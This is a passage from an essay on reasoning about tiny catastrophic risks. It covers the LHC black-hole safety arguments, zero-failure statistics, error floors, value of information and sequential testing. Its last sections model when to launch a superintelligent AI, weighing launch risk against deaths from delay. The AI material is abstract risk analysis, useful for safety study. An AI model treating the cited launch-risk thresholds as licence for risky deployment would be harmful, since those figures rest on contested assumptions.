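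Much of the argument that colliders are safe rests on cosmic rays, which have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. Brookhaven had been running its collider for five years, relying on this argument, when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in it in 2005. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to us even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

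*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, at CERN near Geneva, changed more than once. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the new collider might, if space has hidden extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN group replied that any such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which physicists widely accept but have not observed. The following year a pioneer of the theory questioned the effect, and CERN commissioned another study.

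*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) presents an argument in several layers, beginning with the reasons to expect the black holes to evaporate. If they don't, they should at least keep their electric charge, because the process that would remove it depends on the same quantum principles as evaporation. Cosmic rays would then have been producing charged black holes that stop inside the Earth and the Sun, and neither has been destroyed.

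Giddings and Mangano then suppose that the black holes are stable and neutral after all. Neutral ones made by cosmic rays could fly straight through the Earth, so its survival would no longer be evidence of safety. But they would get stuck in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser. Any kind that could consume the Earth within the Sun's lifetime would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be a billion years old or more. Giddings and Mangano conclude that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

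Ord and colleagues admired the layers but didn't think they settled the matter. Suppose we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments this good is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument.

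A reader commenting on Schneier's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009) argued that a flaw in the safety argument would only mean that physicists hadn't proved the collider safe. That is true, which is why the formula has a separate term for the chance of disaster given a flaw. Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* found Ord's argument unpersuasive because trillions of such collisions have already occurred in nature, and cited the one-in-a-trillion figure. But that figure also depends on an argument. Kent had already warned that evidence from the sky is not fully independent of theory, because working out what cosmic rays should have done requires some theory.

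The physicists mostly defended their argument without estimating the chance that it was wrong. At a conference in Oxford, Mangano mentioned a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup>. Johnson explains that this was the chance of a certain white dwarf surviving if the dangerous physics were true, so it couldn't include the chance of a mistake in the reasoning about white dwarfs. When the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that a danger remained, Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied that their conclusions were robust and that they had made a worst-case assumption wherever they met an uncertainty. Such assumptions protect against unfavorable values of the quantities in a model, but not against something missing from the model, like the lithium reaction at Castle Bravo. CERN told its officials to say that the probability was zero instead of very small.

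Every time somebody found a flaw in the safety case, physicists fixed it and reached the same conclusion. One explanation is that the conclusion was right and didn't depend on any single argument. Johnson suspects that it never changed because nearly all the experts had a stake in the experiment. CERN's John Ellis later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion".

Still, 0.15% doesn't look especially bold for this disaster. It would require hidden dimensions of a suitable size and black holes that neither evaporate nor keep their charge, and that grow fast enough to threaten the Earth but somehow spare old white dwarfs. One mistake in the paper wouldn't make all of that true. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, have since considered astrophysical sources of black holes that earlier work left out. The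 collider's years of safe operation are less reassuring than one might expect, because Johnson describes a scenario in which a black hole might take 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

### What can a clean record show?

When people can repeat an act many times, they can count failures instead of relying on theory. But a perfect record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons that if a complication hasn't happened in *n* operations, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/*n*.

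If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can therefore rule out a death rate above 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

This limit is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. Suppose the standard operation kills 0.5% of patients, and a new one has killed none of its first 300. Someone who treats the upper limit, 1% here, as the new operation's death rate will reject the operation. If we start out knowing nothing about a rate and see no failures in *n* trials, a common formula puts the chance of failure on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2). That is 0.33% here, which favours the new operation. *The Role of Informative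 Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper limits to be conservative can backfire in this way, and recommends using everything known about the risk.

Adding up several limits makes the problem worse, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If ten parts of a machine have each passed 3,000 tests, the upper limit on each part's failure rate is 0.1%, and the ten limits add up to 1%. But if the combined failure rate were 1%, we would expect 30 failures in those tests, and there were none.

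Aircraft software has to meet far stricter standards than surgery. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. It would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. Fixing bugs during testing and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help much. For six real programs, Butler and Finelli calculated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

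Littlewood and Strigini point out that, if we start from ignorance, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Anyone who claims after a test of that length that the program will run for a billion hours must have had strong reasons to believe it beforehand.

The limit is less severe for some systems. Butler and Finelli allow that very slow systems can be practical to test if they receive inputs rarely and testers can run them much faster than in real life. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that measurement is possible in at least one useful case. Cheap computing power has made enormous simulated tests feasible. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that engineers then have to worry about whether the simulator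 is accurate and whether the program that marks the answers is right. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the marking program misses a dangerous kind of failure, running a trillion more tests won't reduce that chance.

### When more checking stops helping

That one in 10,000 is the tests' *error floor*, the lowest residual error that more checking of one kind can establish. In the physicists' example, the floor is one in a million. A year spent improving the calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would reduce the total risk by at most one in a billion.

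Repeating a check does little if the checkers share a blind spot. Johnson recounts that a magnet for the Large Hadron Collider broke apart in a test in 2007 because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews had missed it too. If the reviews had been independent and each had a one-in-ten chance of missing the fault, all four would have missed it only once in 10,000 times.

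A different kind of argument can reduce the risk much more. Suppose a second team studies the experiment using other theories and data, and its argument also has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million. If both teams find the experiment safe, and we still assume a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe when both are wrong, the floor drops from one in a million to one in a billion. If the experiment is in fact dangerous, the second team will almost certainly find out, and the laboratory can cancel it. The second argument therefore removes nearly all of the one-in-a-million risk, about a thousand times as much as the extra year of calculation.

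But two arguments are rarely fully independent. If one in ten of the flaws in the first argument also affects the second, because both teams rely on the same textbook physics, the floor drops only to one in ten million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that compared 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

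Independence is also hard to establish by testing. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran them for a century would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would estimate the rate of joint failures at one in ten billion hours, which is a thousand times too low.

Combining different kinds of evidence helps. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider pairing a complex program with a backup so simple that it may have no faults. Engineers can test the complex program but must assume it has bugs. If it fails once in 1,000 uses and there is a separate 1% chance that the backup has any fault, both fail together at most once in 100,000 uses. Ord and colleagues also recommend independent replication, and a "red" team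 that tries to show that the danger is real while a "blue" team makes the assessment.

People can also reduce the chance that a flawed estimate leads to disaster. Unlike a better calculation of how a microbe spreads, a second containment barrier protects against one that escapes even if the staff have badly misjudged its spread.

When the reported risk is already far below the floor, the laboratory should stop refining that calculation, even if the stakes are high enough to justify more work of another kind. A laboratory that demands an extremely low figure before acting may never act. Under the same assumptions about flaws, physicists would need four fully independent arguments, each ruling out the disaster if sound, to establish a risk of 10<sup>−15</sup>, like Kent's limit. They would be unlikely to find four for a single collider.

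### Does this rule out everything?

No argument is certain to be sound, so nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Some philosophers would accept severe restrictions because such risks can't be ruled out. *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008) reports Nicholas Shackel's view that we should never take an avoidable risk of destroying all present and future goodness, however good the results might be.

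Ord and colleagues don't go that far. They say that a remaining risk can be acceptable if it is small enough relative to the stakes. There is no plausible way for the pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than holding on to it, and the two possibilities cancel out. (Someone who worries that the two probabilities aren't exactly equal faces Pascal's mugging again.) But physicists had described a mechanism by which the collider might destroy the world, and they had to give reasons for ruling it out.

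The lowest believable estimate also varies from one subject to another. A lottery ticket can have a one-in-ten-million chance of winning, and we have good reason to believe that figure because the mechanism is simple and the organisers have sold many tickets. If we refused to believe any probability below one in a million, we would greatly overestimate the value of a ticket.

Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should accept the physicists' estimate of one in a billion. The 10% chance that they are right still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the physicists' figure.

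The same correction applies to the dangers of waiting. If experts say that postponing a vaccine carries only a one-in-a-billion risk of a catastrophic epidemic, their argument may be flawed too. If the lowest credible estimate of risk is the same for acting and waiting, the chance of a hidden mistake is no reason to prefer waiting.

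## When is one more round of checking worth its cost?

A laboratory that has refined one calculation as far as it can may still commission a different kind of check, and then another. Each takes time and money, so the staff need to know what it is worth. If a check provides information but doesn't make the experiment safer, its worth depends on how much it improves their decision.

The *value of information* is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the value of statistical samples in a 1961 textbook, and Ronald Howard developed information value theory in 1966.

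### What can a check be worth?

Suppose an experiment gains 10 units of value if it is safe and loses 990 if it isn't, so the stakes are 1,000. Cancelling it gains and loses nothing. If the staff think there is a 0.5% chance that it is unsafe, running it has an expected value of 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, so they should go ahead. They should cancel only if the risk turns out to be above 1%, because the expected value is then below zero.

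A test that never makes a mistake would have a 99.5% chance of showing that the experiment is safe, in which case the staff would run it and gain 10. Otherwise they would cancel. Their expected value with the test is 9.95, which is 4.95 higher than without it. This difference is the value of *perfect information*, which *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* describes as an upper bound on what any survey or other investigation is worth. No check is therefore worth more than 4.95 to the laboratory, even though a failure would lose 990.

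Real tests are less reliable. They miss some dangers and raise false alarms about some safe experiments.

| Test | Chance of an alarm if unsafe | Chance of an alarm if safe | Risk after an alarm | Best response to an alarm | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | Cancel | 4.95 |
| Fairly good | 80% | 10% | 3.9% | Cancel | 2.97 |
| Oversensitive | 80% | 60% | 0.67% | Run it anyway | 0 |

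The fairly good test prevents 80% of the disasters, which adds 3.96 in expected value. Its false alarms stop about a tenth of the safe experiments, which subtracts about 0.99, so the test's net value is 2.97.

The oversensitive test is worth nothing because its result can't change the decision. An alarm raises the estimated risk from 0.5% to 0.67%, which is still below the 1% threshold, so the staff should run the experiment either way. Even the perfect test would be worthless to a director who would go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom makes the same point about safety tests for AI systems.

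Checks become more valuable as the possible disaster gets worse, but only up to a point. If the disaster would lose 1,980 instead of 990, perfect information is worth twice as much, 9.90. But if it would lose more than 1,990, the staff should cancel the experiment unless they learn something reassuring. A check can then help only by allowing them to run a safe experiment after all, which is worth at most 9.95. So even if the disaster would lose a trillion, no check is worth more than 9.95 to the laboratory.

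This limit holds only if cancelling is safe. A patient who wrongly refuses an operation, for example, may die of the disease. If wrongly acting and wrongly cancelling would lose about the same large amount, the value of information keeps growing with the stakes.

### Can free evidence do any harm?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. He was answering a puzzle raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) describes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Suppose you are thinking of betting on a horse, and you can work out its probability of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding, or given that and much other evidence. The puzzle is why it is better to base your bet on the second probability if both are correct for the evidence they use.

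Good's answer was that you will, on average, make better choices with it. His proof compares two plans you could make before seeing the result of a test. One is to take whichever act is best given the result. The other is to ignore the result and do what you would have done without the test. The first plan can't be worse on average, and it is better unless the same act is best whatever the result, as with the oversensitive test.

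The fairly good test helps only on average, and about one time in ten it would lead the laboratory to cancel a safe experiment. The staff should still want the test, because the disasters it prevents matter more than the safe experiments they lose.

Others had found versions of the result before Good. Frank Ramsey proved one in an unpublished note, which Brian Skyrms found in Ramsey's archive in 1986. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and the statistician L. J. Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954.

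Good's theorem has several conditions. Good himself required that the cost of the observation be negligible. He also assumed that people revise their probabilities correctly when they see the evidence and then maximise expected utility. And making the observation must not change how well the available acts would turn out. Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the conclusion is plainly false without such conditions. For example, a pressure test can weaken the tank, and a frightening scan can lead a patient to panic and make a worse choice than they would have made in ignorance. The theorem also doesn't cover people who ignore small probabilities, as in Kosonen's example of the two boxes, because they aren't maximising expected utility.

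When the conditions hold, only the time or resources a check takes can justify refusing it. This doesn't justify refining forever, because every real check takes some time or resources, and a check that can't change the decision isn't worth even a small delay.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Tests often come one at a time, and one must decide after each whether to stop. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis ran into this problem during the Second World War as analysts in the US government's Statistical Research Group. It led the mathematician Abraham Wald to invent sequential analysis, as Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. Wald published his method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

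Suppose a device is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one passes each trial with probability 2/3 and a bad one with probability 1/3. The test works like this:

1. Before starting, decide how strong the evidence must be. Here, we want odds of about 1,000 to 1.
2. Run a trial. A good device is twice as likely as a bad one to pass, so a pass doubles the odds that the device is good. A fail halves them.
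3. Accept the device if the odds that it is good reach 1,024 to 1, and reject it if the odds that it is bad reach 1,024 to 1. Otherwise, run another trial.

After *s* passes and *f* fails, the odds that the device is good are 2<sup>*s* − *f*</sup> to 1, so only the difference between passes and fails matters. Since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, testing ends when either count is ten ahead, and the chance of a wrong decision is then one in 1,025.

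With a good device, the lead of passes over fails grows by an average of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 per trial, so it takes about 30 trials to reach ten. Someone who fixed the number of trials in advance and went with the majority would need about 80 for the same error rate. Wald's method saves trials because it stops early when the evidence is clear.

The general rule uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the results so far are if the device is good than if it is bad. Let *α* be the chance we will tolerate of accepting a bad device, and *β* the chance we will tolerate of rejecting a good one. We continue testing while

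*β*/(1 − *α*) < likelihood ratio < (1 − *β*)/*α*.

We accept the device if the ratio reaches the upper boundary and reject it if the ratio reaches the lower one. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

The numbers of passes and fails can stay almost equal for a long time, so there is no maximum number of checks. But *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that the best policy makes, on average, no more checks than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a check. (This is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, not the philosopher who wrote about fanaticism.) In the laboratory's case, perfect information is worth 4.95. If each check costs 0.1, the best policy makes at most about 50 checks on average, and it is certain to stop eventually.

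### Why looking one step ahead can mislead

A check that would be worth nothing if it were the last can be valuable when another follows it. Suppose the risk starts at 0.5%, and the laboratory can run trials that a safe experiment passes with probability 2/3 and an unsafe one with probability 1/3. One fail raises the risk to just under 1%, which isn't enough to make the staff cancel, so a single trial is worth nothing. Two fails raise it to about 2%, and the staff should then cancel, so having both results is worth about 1.09.

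It is better to run the first trial, and a second only if the first fails, if each trial costs less than about 0.8. Someone who looked only one step ahead would never run the first trial.

Hay and colleagues note that the one-step rule tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one result to change somebody's mind. They also prove that it never continues too long: if the next check is worth making when judged alone, the best policy also continues checking. If the next check isn't worth making when judged alone, that isn't a sufficient reason to stop. Stopping is justified if the next check would still not be worth making after any results that further checks could produce.

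### How much more checking do higher stakes require?

Let *S* be the loss from a wrong decision in either direction, and let *a* be the chance of error that remains when we stop. Each test costs *c* and yields *D* units of information, where *D* is the average amount by which a test raises the natural log-odds of the true hypothesis. In the device example, *D* is (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23.

If we start at even odds, getting the error down to a small *a* means raising the odds to about 1/*a*, which takes ln(1/*a*)/*D* tests. The total expected cost is therefore roughly

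*Sa* + (*c*/*D*) ln(1/*a*).

The first term is the expected loss from a wrong decision, and the second is the cost of the tests. Reducing *a* lowers the first and raises the second. The total is smallest when the two changes balance, which happens when *S* = *c*/(*Da*). So the best residual error is

*a* = *c*/(*SD*).

The table shows what this implies if each test costs 1 and yields 0.1 units of information.

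| Stakes | Best residual error | Number of tests | Expected loss from the remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 115 | 10 |
| 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> | 184 | 10 |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>−11</sup> | 253 | 10 |
| 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>−37</sup> | 852 | 10 |

Raising the stakes from a million to a trillion makes the acceptable error a million times smaller, but it raises the number of tests only from about 115 to about 253. Every tenfold increase in the stakes adds 23 tests. Even someone who counts all of Bostrom's 10<sup>38</sup> future lives should stop after about 852 tests if each test means one life lost. If tests were really like this, astronomical stakes would call for extraordinary confidence, but fewer than a thousand tests would be enough to reach it.

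The result is different if each test exposes the whole payoff to some danger. If that danger has probability *h*, a test costs *hS* in expectation. Putting *hS* in place of *c* gives

*a* = *h*/*D*.

The stakes cancel out, as they did when each week's delay lost a fixed fraction of them. If *h* is one in a million and *D* is still 0.1, one should stop after about 115 tests, when the chance of error has fallen to one in 100,000, whether a million or 10<sup>38</sup> lives are at stake.

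Most tests have both kinds of cost. One should then stop testing when the chance of error falls to *c*/(*SD*) + *h*/*D*. As the stakes grow, the first term shrinks toward zero, leaving only the second. Suppose each test takes a day, and success would end the risk of natural catastrophe, which Ord puts at one in 10,000 per century, or about 2.7 in a billion per day. However high the stakes, one should stop when the chance of error reaches about three in 100 million, after around 174 days.

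### When the tests stop adding up

The number of tests grows so slowly because each test is assumed to yield as much information as the one before. That is true of independent trials of a device, but not of checks that tend to miss the same errors.

Suppose the first test yields 0.1 units of information and each later test yields 1% less than the one before. Even an endless series of tests then adds up to only 10 units, so if we start from even odds, the chance of error never falls below about one in 22,000. If each test instead yields 10% less than the one before, the total is only 1 unit, and the chance of error never falls below about 27%.

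The error floor also limits what the tests can achieve. If the floor is one in a million and a trillion is at stake, the expected loss stays at about a million however many tests one runs. The 253 tests are still worth running because together they cost so little, but a different kind of check that halved the floor would be worth about 500,000, nearly two thousand times the cost of all the tests.

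### Testing something that is getting safer

Unlike Wald's device, an AI system may change between tests because people are working to make it safer. Bostrom models this using the imperfect tests described earlier, each of which the system fails with a probability equal to its true chance of causing a catastrophe.

When the system first becomes available, its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work then reduces the risk, very quickly for the first weeks or months, fairly quickly for about another year, more slowly for several years, and hardly at all after that. Each time the work has cut the risk by another fifth, there is a new test. The decision-maker uses each result to update the probabilities of the seven starting risks, and can launch at any time.

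His assumptions imply the following estimates of the risk.

| Test results | At the start | After one round of work | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 50% | 40% | 32% |
| Passes every test | 50% | 24% | 13% |
| Fails every test | 50% | 64% | 56% |

The work is the same in every row, and after two rounds the true risk is 36% below its starting level, whatever that was. But someone should estimate the risk at 13% after seeing two passes and at 56% after seeing two fails. A person who had decided in advance to launch after two rounds would launch in both cases.

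Bostrom calculated the best policy by working backwards through time in steps of about 18 days. The policy specifies whether to launch or wait for each combination of date and evidence. A system that keeps passing tests is launched early, and one that keeps failing is launched late. The date matters because there is less to gain from waiting once safety work has slowed down. In most of his scenarios, the expected delay is short but above zero. The wait is longer for systems that were very risky to begin with, while others are typically launched within a year or two.

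Bostrom compared this with the best fixed delay for someone who starts out equally uncertain but never runs a test. Testing always raised expected utility, sometimes by leading to an earlier launch and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. That fits Good's theorem, since tests in the model carry no penalty. The improvement was small in percentage terms, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. He adds that researchers can also learn what to fix from real tests, a benefit his model leaves out.

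The model assumes that test results are linked to risk. If a dangerous system is as likely to pass as a safe one, a pass should not change the risk estimate.

### How long should one spend deciding how long to check?

Working out the value of a check takes effort too. Thorstad (2022) describes the resulting problem in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*. Suppose you are deciding how much to save for retirement this year. You could pick a sum immediately or think about it first. If you think first, you also have to choose how. You could choose a method immediately or compare several, but then you need a way to compare them. This seems to go on forever, and each level takes more time.

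The value of information applies to thinking as well as to experiments. Good saw that people's probabilities can change through thought alone, and he wanted a theory of rationality that accounted for the time and effort of deliberation. In *The Algorithmic Mind*, Icard (2014) gives the example of a driver choosing between two highways. Thinking about the traffic and the roadworks will probably improve the choice, but a driver who is already heading for the fork at top speed should just pick a highway.

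The laboratory can gain at most 4.95, the value of perfect information, from anything it learns before acting. In principle, then, it should spend less than that in total on tests, on choosing the tests, and on deciding how carefully to choose them. This limit rules out deliberating forever, but it doesn't tell the staff how to divide their time.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a practical way for computer programs to decide whether to keep computing. They defined the value of a computation as the improvement it is expected to make in the eventual decision, minus its cost. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, this value includes the benefits and costs of any later computations. A program should keep computing as long as some computation has a positive value, and then act.

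Calculating these values exactly would defeat the purpose, because deciding what to compute is often harder than the original problem, as Russell and Subramanian observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. So Russell and Wefald valued each computation as if it would be the last one before acting, and used quick estimates of how much each kind of computation usually helps, which the program could learn from experience. The program reasons about its own reasoning at only one level, and the computation time this takes is negligible.

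Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* tests the approach on the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat one that used a standard search method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs judged positions in the same way, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine. Icard reports that the search was thirteen times as efficient. Russell and Wefald acknowledged that treating each computation as the last is not justified in general, and it has the same weakness that made the laboratory refuse its first trial.

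People still use the approach. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies it to AI agents that operate other software through its on-screen interface and must decide when to stop reasoning and verifying. According to the paper, these agents may have to act on their surroundings to make an observation, so checking and acting are not always separate.

Icard objects that the one-level treatment leaves out the effort of formulating the problem and working out the best strategy. He suggests a monitor that makes a very simple choice between thinking and acting, at the start and again after every bout of thought. The monitor works like a reflex, so the question of how long it should deliberate doesn't arise. If it selects thinking, the person can think about anything, including how to think.

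Other theorists have tried to resolve the regress by proving that the series of ever larger decision problems approaches a limit and then finding the best choice there. Thorstad replies that this limiting problem is very unlike those that people with limited time face. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) instead accepts that reasoning at the highest level will be less than optimal, because "at some level, one has to take one's chances."

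A rough estimate of when to stop can be good enough, because stopping somewhat too early or too late adds little to the expected cost. With a trillion at stake in the earlier table, the best plan has a total expected cost of about 263. Stopping ten tests too early adds about 7, and stopping ten too late adds about 4. Overestimating the stakes tenfold adds about 14 through too much testing, while underestimating them tenfold adds about 67 through too little. So it makes sense to err slightly on the side of more tests, but hardly any sense to spend 50 units working out the exact number.

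Russell and Subramanian also suggest choosing a good program once instead of choosing the best deliberation for every decision. The effort of designing the program is then spread over all the decisions it will make. Hospitals do much the same when they refer patients for surgery once an aneurysm reaches a certain size. Researchers spent years on trials to find a good threshold, and a surgeon can now apply it in minutes.

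When a decision comes only once, such as the first launch of a superintelligent system, nobody can spread the time spent working out a stopping rule over many decisions. But the people in charge can work out the rule while others are still building the system, so that it doesn't delay the launch.

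## What does waiting cost, and how long is the best delay?

To work out a stopping rule in advance, we need some estimate of how much is lost by waiting. If a superintelligent system could cure most diseases, people who die before the launch miss the cures. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. The survivors get the benefits later. Each year of delay also carries some chance of a nuclear war or an engineered plague that the system might have prevented.

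The best delay depends heavily on which of these losses we count. Two simple models give almost the same formula, but with very different inputs.

### If only humanity's survival counts

Bostrom cites a minimalist 2021 model by Damon Binder, in which the only aim is to maximise the chance that humanity reaches a safe future. Each year before launch, some other catastrophe wipes out humanity with probability *m*. A launch either fails and kills everyone, with probability *p*, or succeeds and ends all such dangers. Safety work reduces *p* by a fraction *r* each year.

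Launching now succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. Waiting a year loses about *m*(1 − *p*) of that, because another catastrophe might come first, but the safety work gains about *rp*. So waiting is worthwhile as long as *rp* is greater than *m*(1 − *p*), which means as long as

*p* > *m*/(*m* + *r*).

If *m* is 0.1% and *r* is 10%, the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. When the launch risk is 5%, another year of work lowers that risk by half a percentage point and adds less than a tenth of a point of other risk. When the launch risk is 1%, the two amounts are about equal, so it is time to launch.

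If safety work stops making progress, *r* is zero and the threshold rises to 100%. In the model, launching a system with any chance of success is then better than waiting, because a constant yearly risk eventually makes extinction certain. This would not follow if something other than superintelligence could bring the yearly risk down towards zero.

A government that cares mainly about its own survival will use a larger *m*. If it sees a 1% chance each year that a war will destroy it, its threshold for launching is about 9%. As a result, a new safety technique can make things more dangerous. If researchers publish one that lowers the launch risk from 12% to 8%, the government will launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was 1%.

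### If only people now alive count

Bostrom asks instead what would give existing people the longest lives. Their yearly death rate is *m*<sub>0</sub> before a launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> after a successful one, and the average remaining life is one divided by the rate. He again uses 2.5% for *m*<sub>0</sub>, which gives forty more years. For *m*<sub>1</sub>, he assumes that everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives 1,400 years.

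Launching now gives each person (1 − *p*)/*m*<sub>1</sub> years on average. Waiting a year has three effects:

- The person lives through most of that year whatever happens later, which gains about one year.
- Safety work makes success more likely, which gains about *rp*/*m*<sub>1</sub> years.
- The person may die before the launch, which loses about *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*)/*m*<sub>1</sub> years.

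The gains and the loss balance when

*p* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. From a starting risk of 50%, it takes about 9 years to get there. With the same rate of progress, reaching Binder's threshold takes about 38 years. (These figures treat the fall as continuous, which makes *r* 10.5%.)

| Launch date | Chance that humanity reaches a safe future | Average years left for people now alive |
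|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 |
| After 9.4 years | 81% | 910 |
| After 38 years | 95% | 560 |
| Never | 0% | 40 |

The whole gap comes from whose losses each model counts. In Binder's model, a death from cancer during the wait doesn't affect the outcome because humanity carries on, while Bostrom's counts it as the loss of a chance at 1,400 years of life. By Bostrom's figures, 61% of the people now alive would die during a 38-year wait, so for them waiting is worse than an immediate launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

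The rate of safety progress matters a lot too. The next table also starts from a 50% risk.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Binder: risk at launch | Binder: delay | Bostrom: risk at launch | Bostrom: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 170 years | 50% | none |
| 5% | 1.9% | 64 years | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 0.9% | 38 years | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 0.14% | 8.4 years | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
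| 90% | 0.04% | 3.1 years | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

In Bostrom's model, both very fast and very slow progress on safety favour an early launch. When progress is fast, the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime. The best delay is longest when progress is between these extremes, especially if the starting risk is high.

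The 2.5% death rate looks too high. It implies about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times Bostrom's own figure. Although people have an average of forty years left, fewer than one in forty die each year, because most are fairly young and will die decades from now. The actual rate is about 0.8%. Using that in the formula lowers the threshold to 6% and lengthens the best delay from 9 years to nearly 20. The rate would rise as the same people grew older, so the best delay is somewhere between those figures.

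The best delay also differs from person to person, which the averages don't show. With a constant death rate, someone who expects to live ten more years would want to launch in about four months, while someone who expects to live sixty would want to wait 13 years. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch, so in this model they have no reason yet to accept any launch risk.

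Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would bring the launch date forward, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and can't wait as long. The view that a person who reaches seventy has had a full life would push the date back, because the young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch. He rejects that view, arguing that we undervalue long lives because old age is now so often painful and lonely.

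### What does the 97% figure mean?

The best-known number in Bostrom's paper, 97%, comes from an even simpler comparison, between launching immediately and never launching. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it gives existing people longer lives on average when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true whenever *x* is below 97%. If a success would add only twenty years to the average life, the limit drops to 33%.

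It doesn't follow that anyone should launch at a risk of 97%, because waiting is usually an option. Suppose the risk is 95% and falls by 10% a year. Launching immediately gives people an average of 70 years, compared with 40 if no one ever launches. But waiting 15 years, until the risk is 19%, gives them an average of nearly 790. The 97% figure applies only to the choice between launching now and never launching. If a success would really let existing people live for 1,400 years, even a gamble that bad is better for them than never launching.

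### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds features that could change the answer. The table shows the results of his formulas for the example in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Risk at launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Benefits discounted at 3% a year | 15% | 11.3 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after a success | 25% | 6.7 years |
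| Discounting, and life ten times as good | 32% | 4.1 years |
| Discounting, life twice as good, and risk aversion | 21% | 8.4 years |

Discounting at a rate *ρ* changes the threshold to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *ρ* + *r*). Impatient people wait longer, because the years gained from a success are mostly centuries away and count for very little, while the danger of dying soon in a failed launch counts almost in full.

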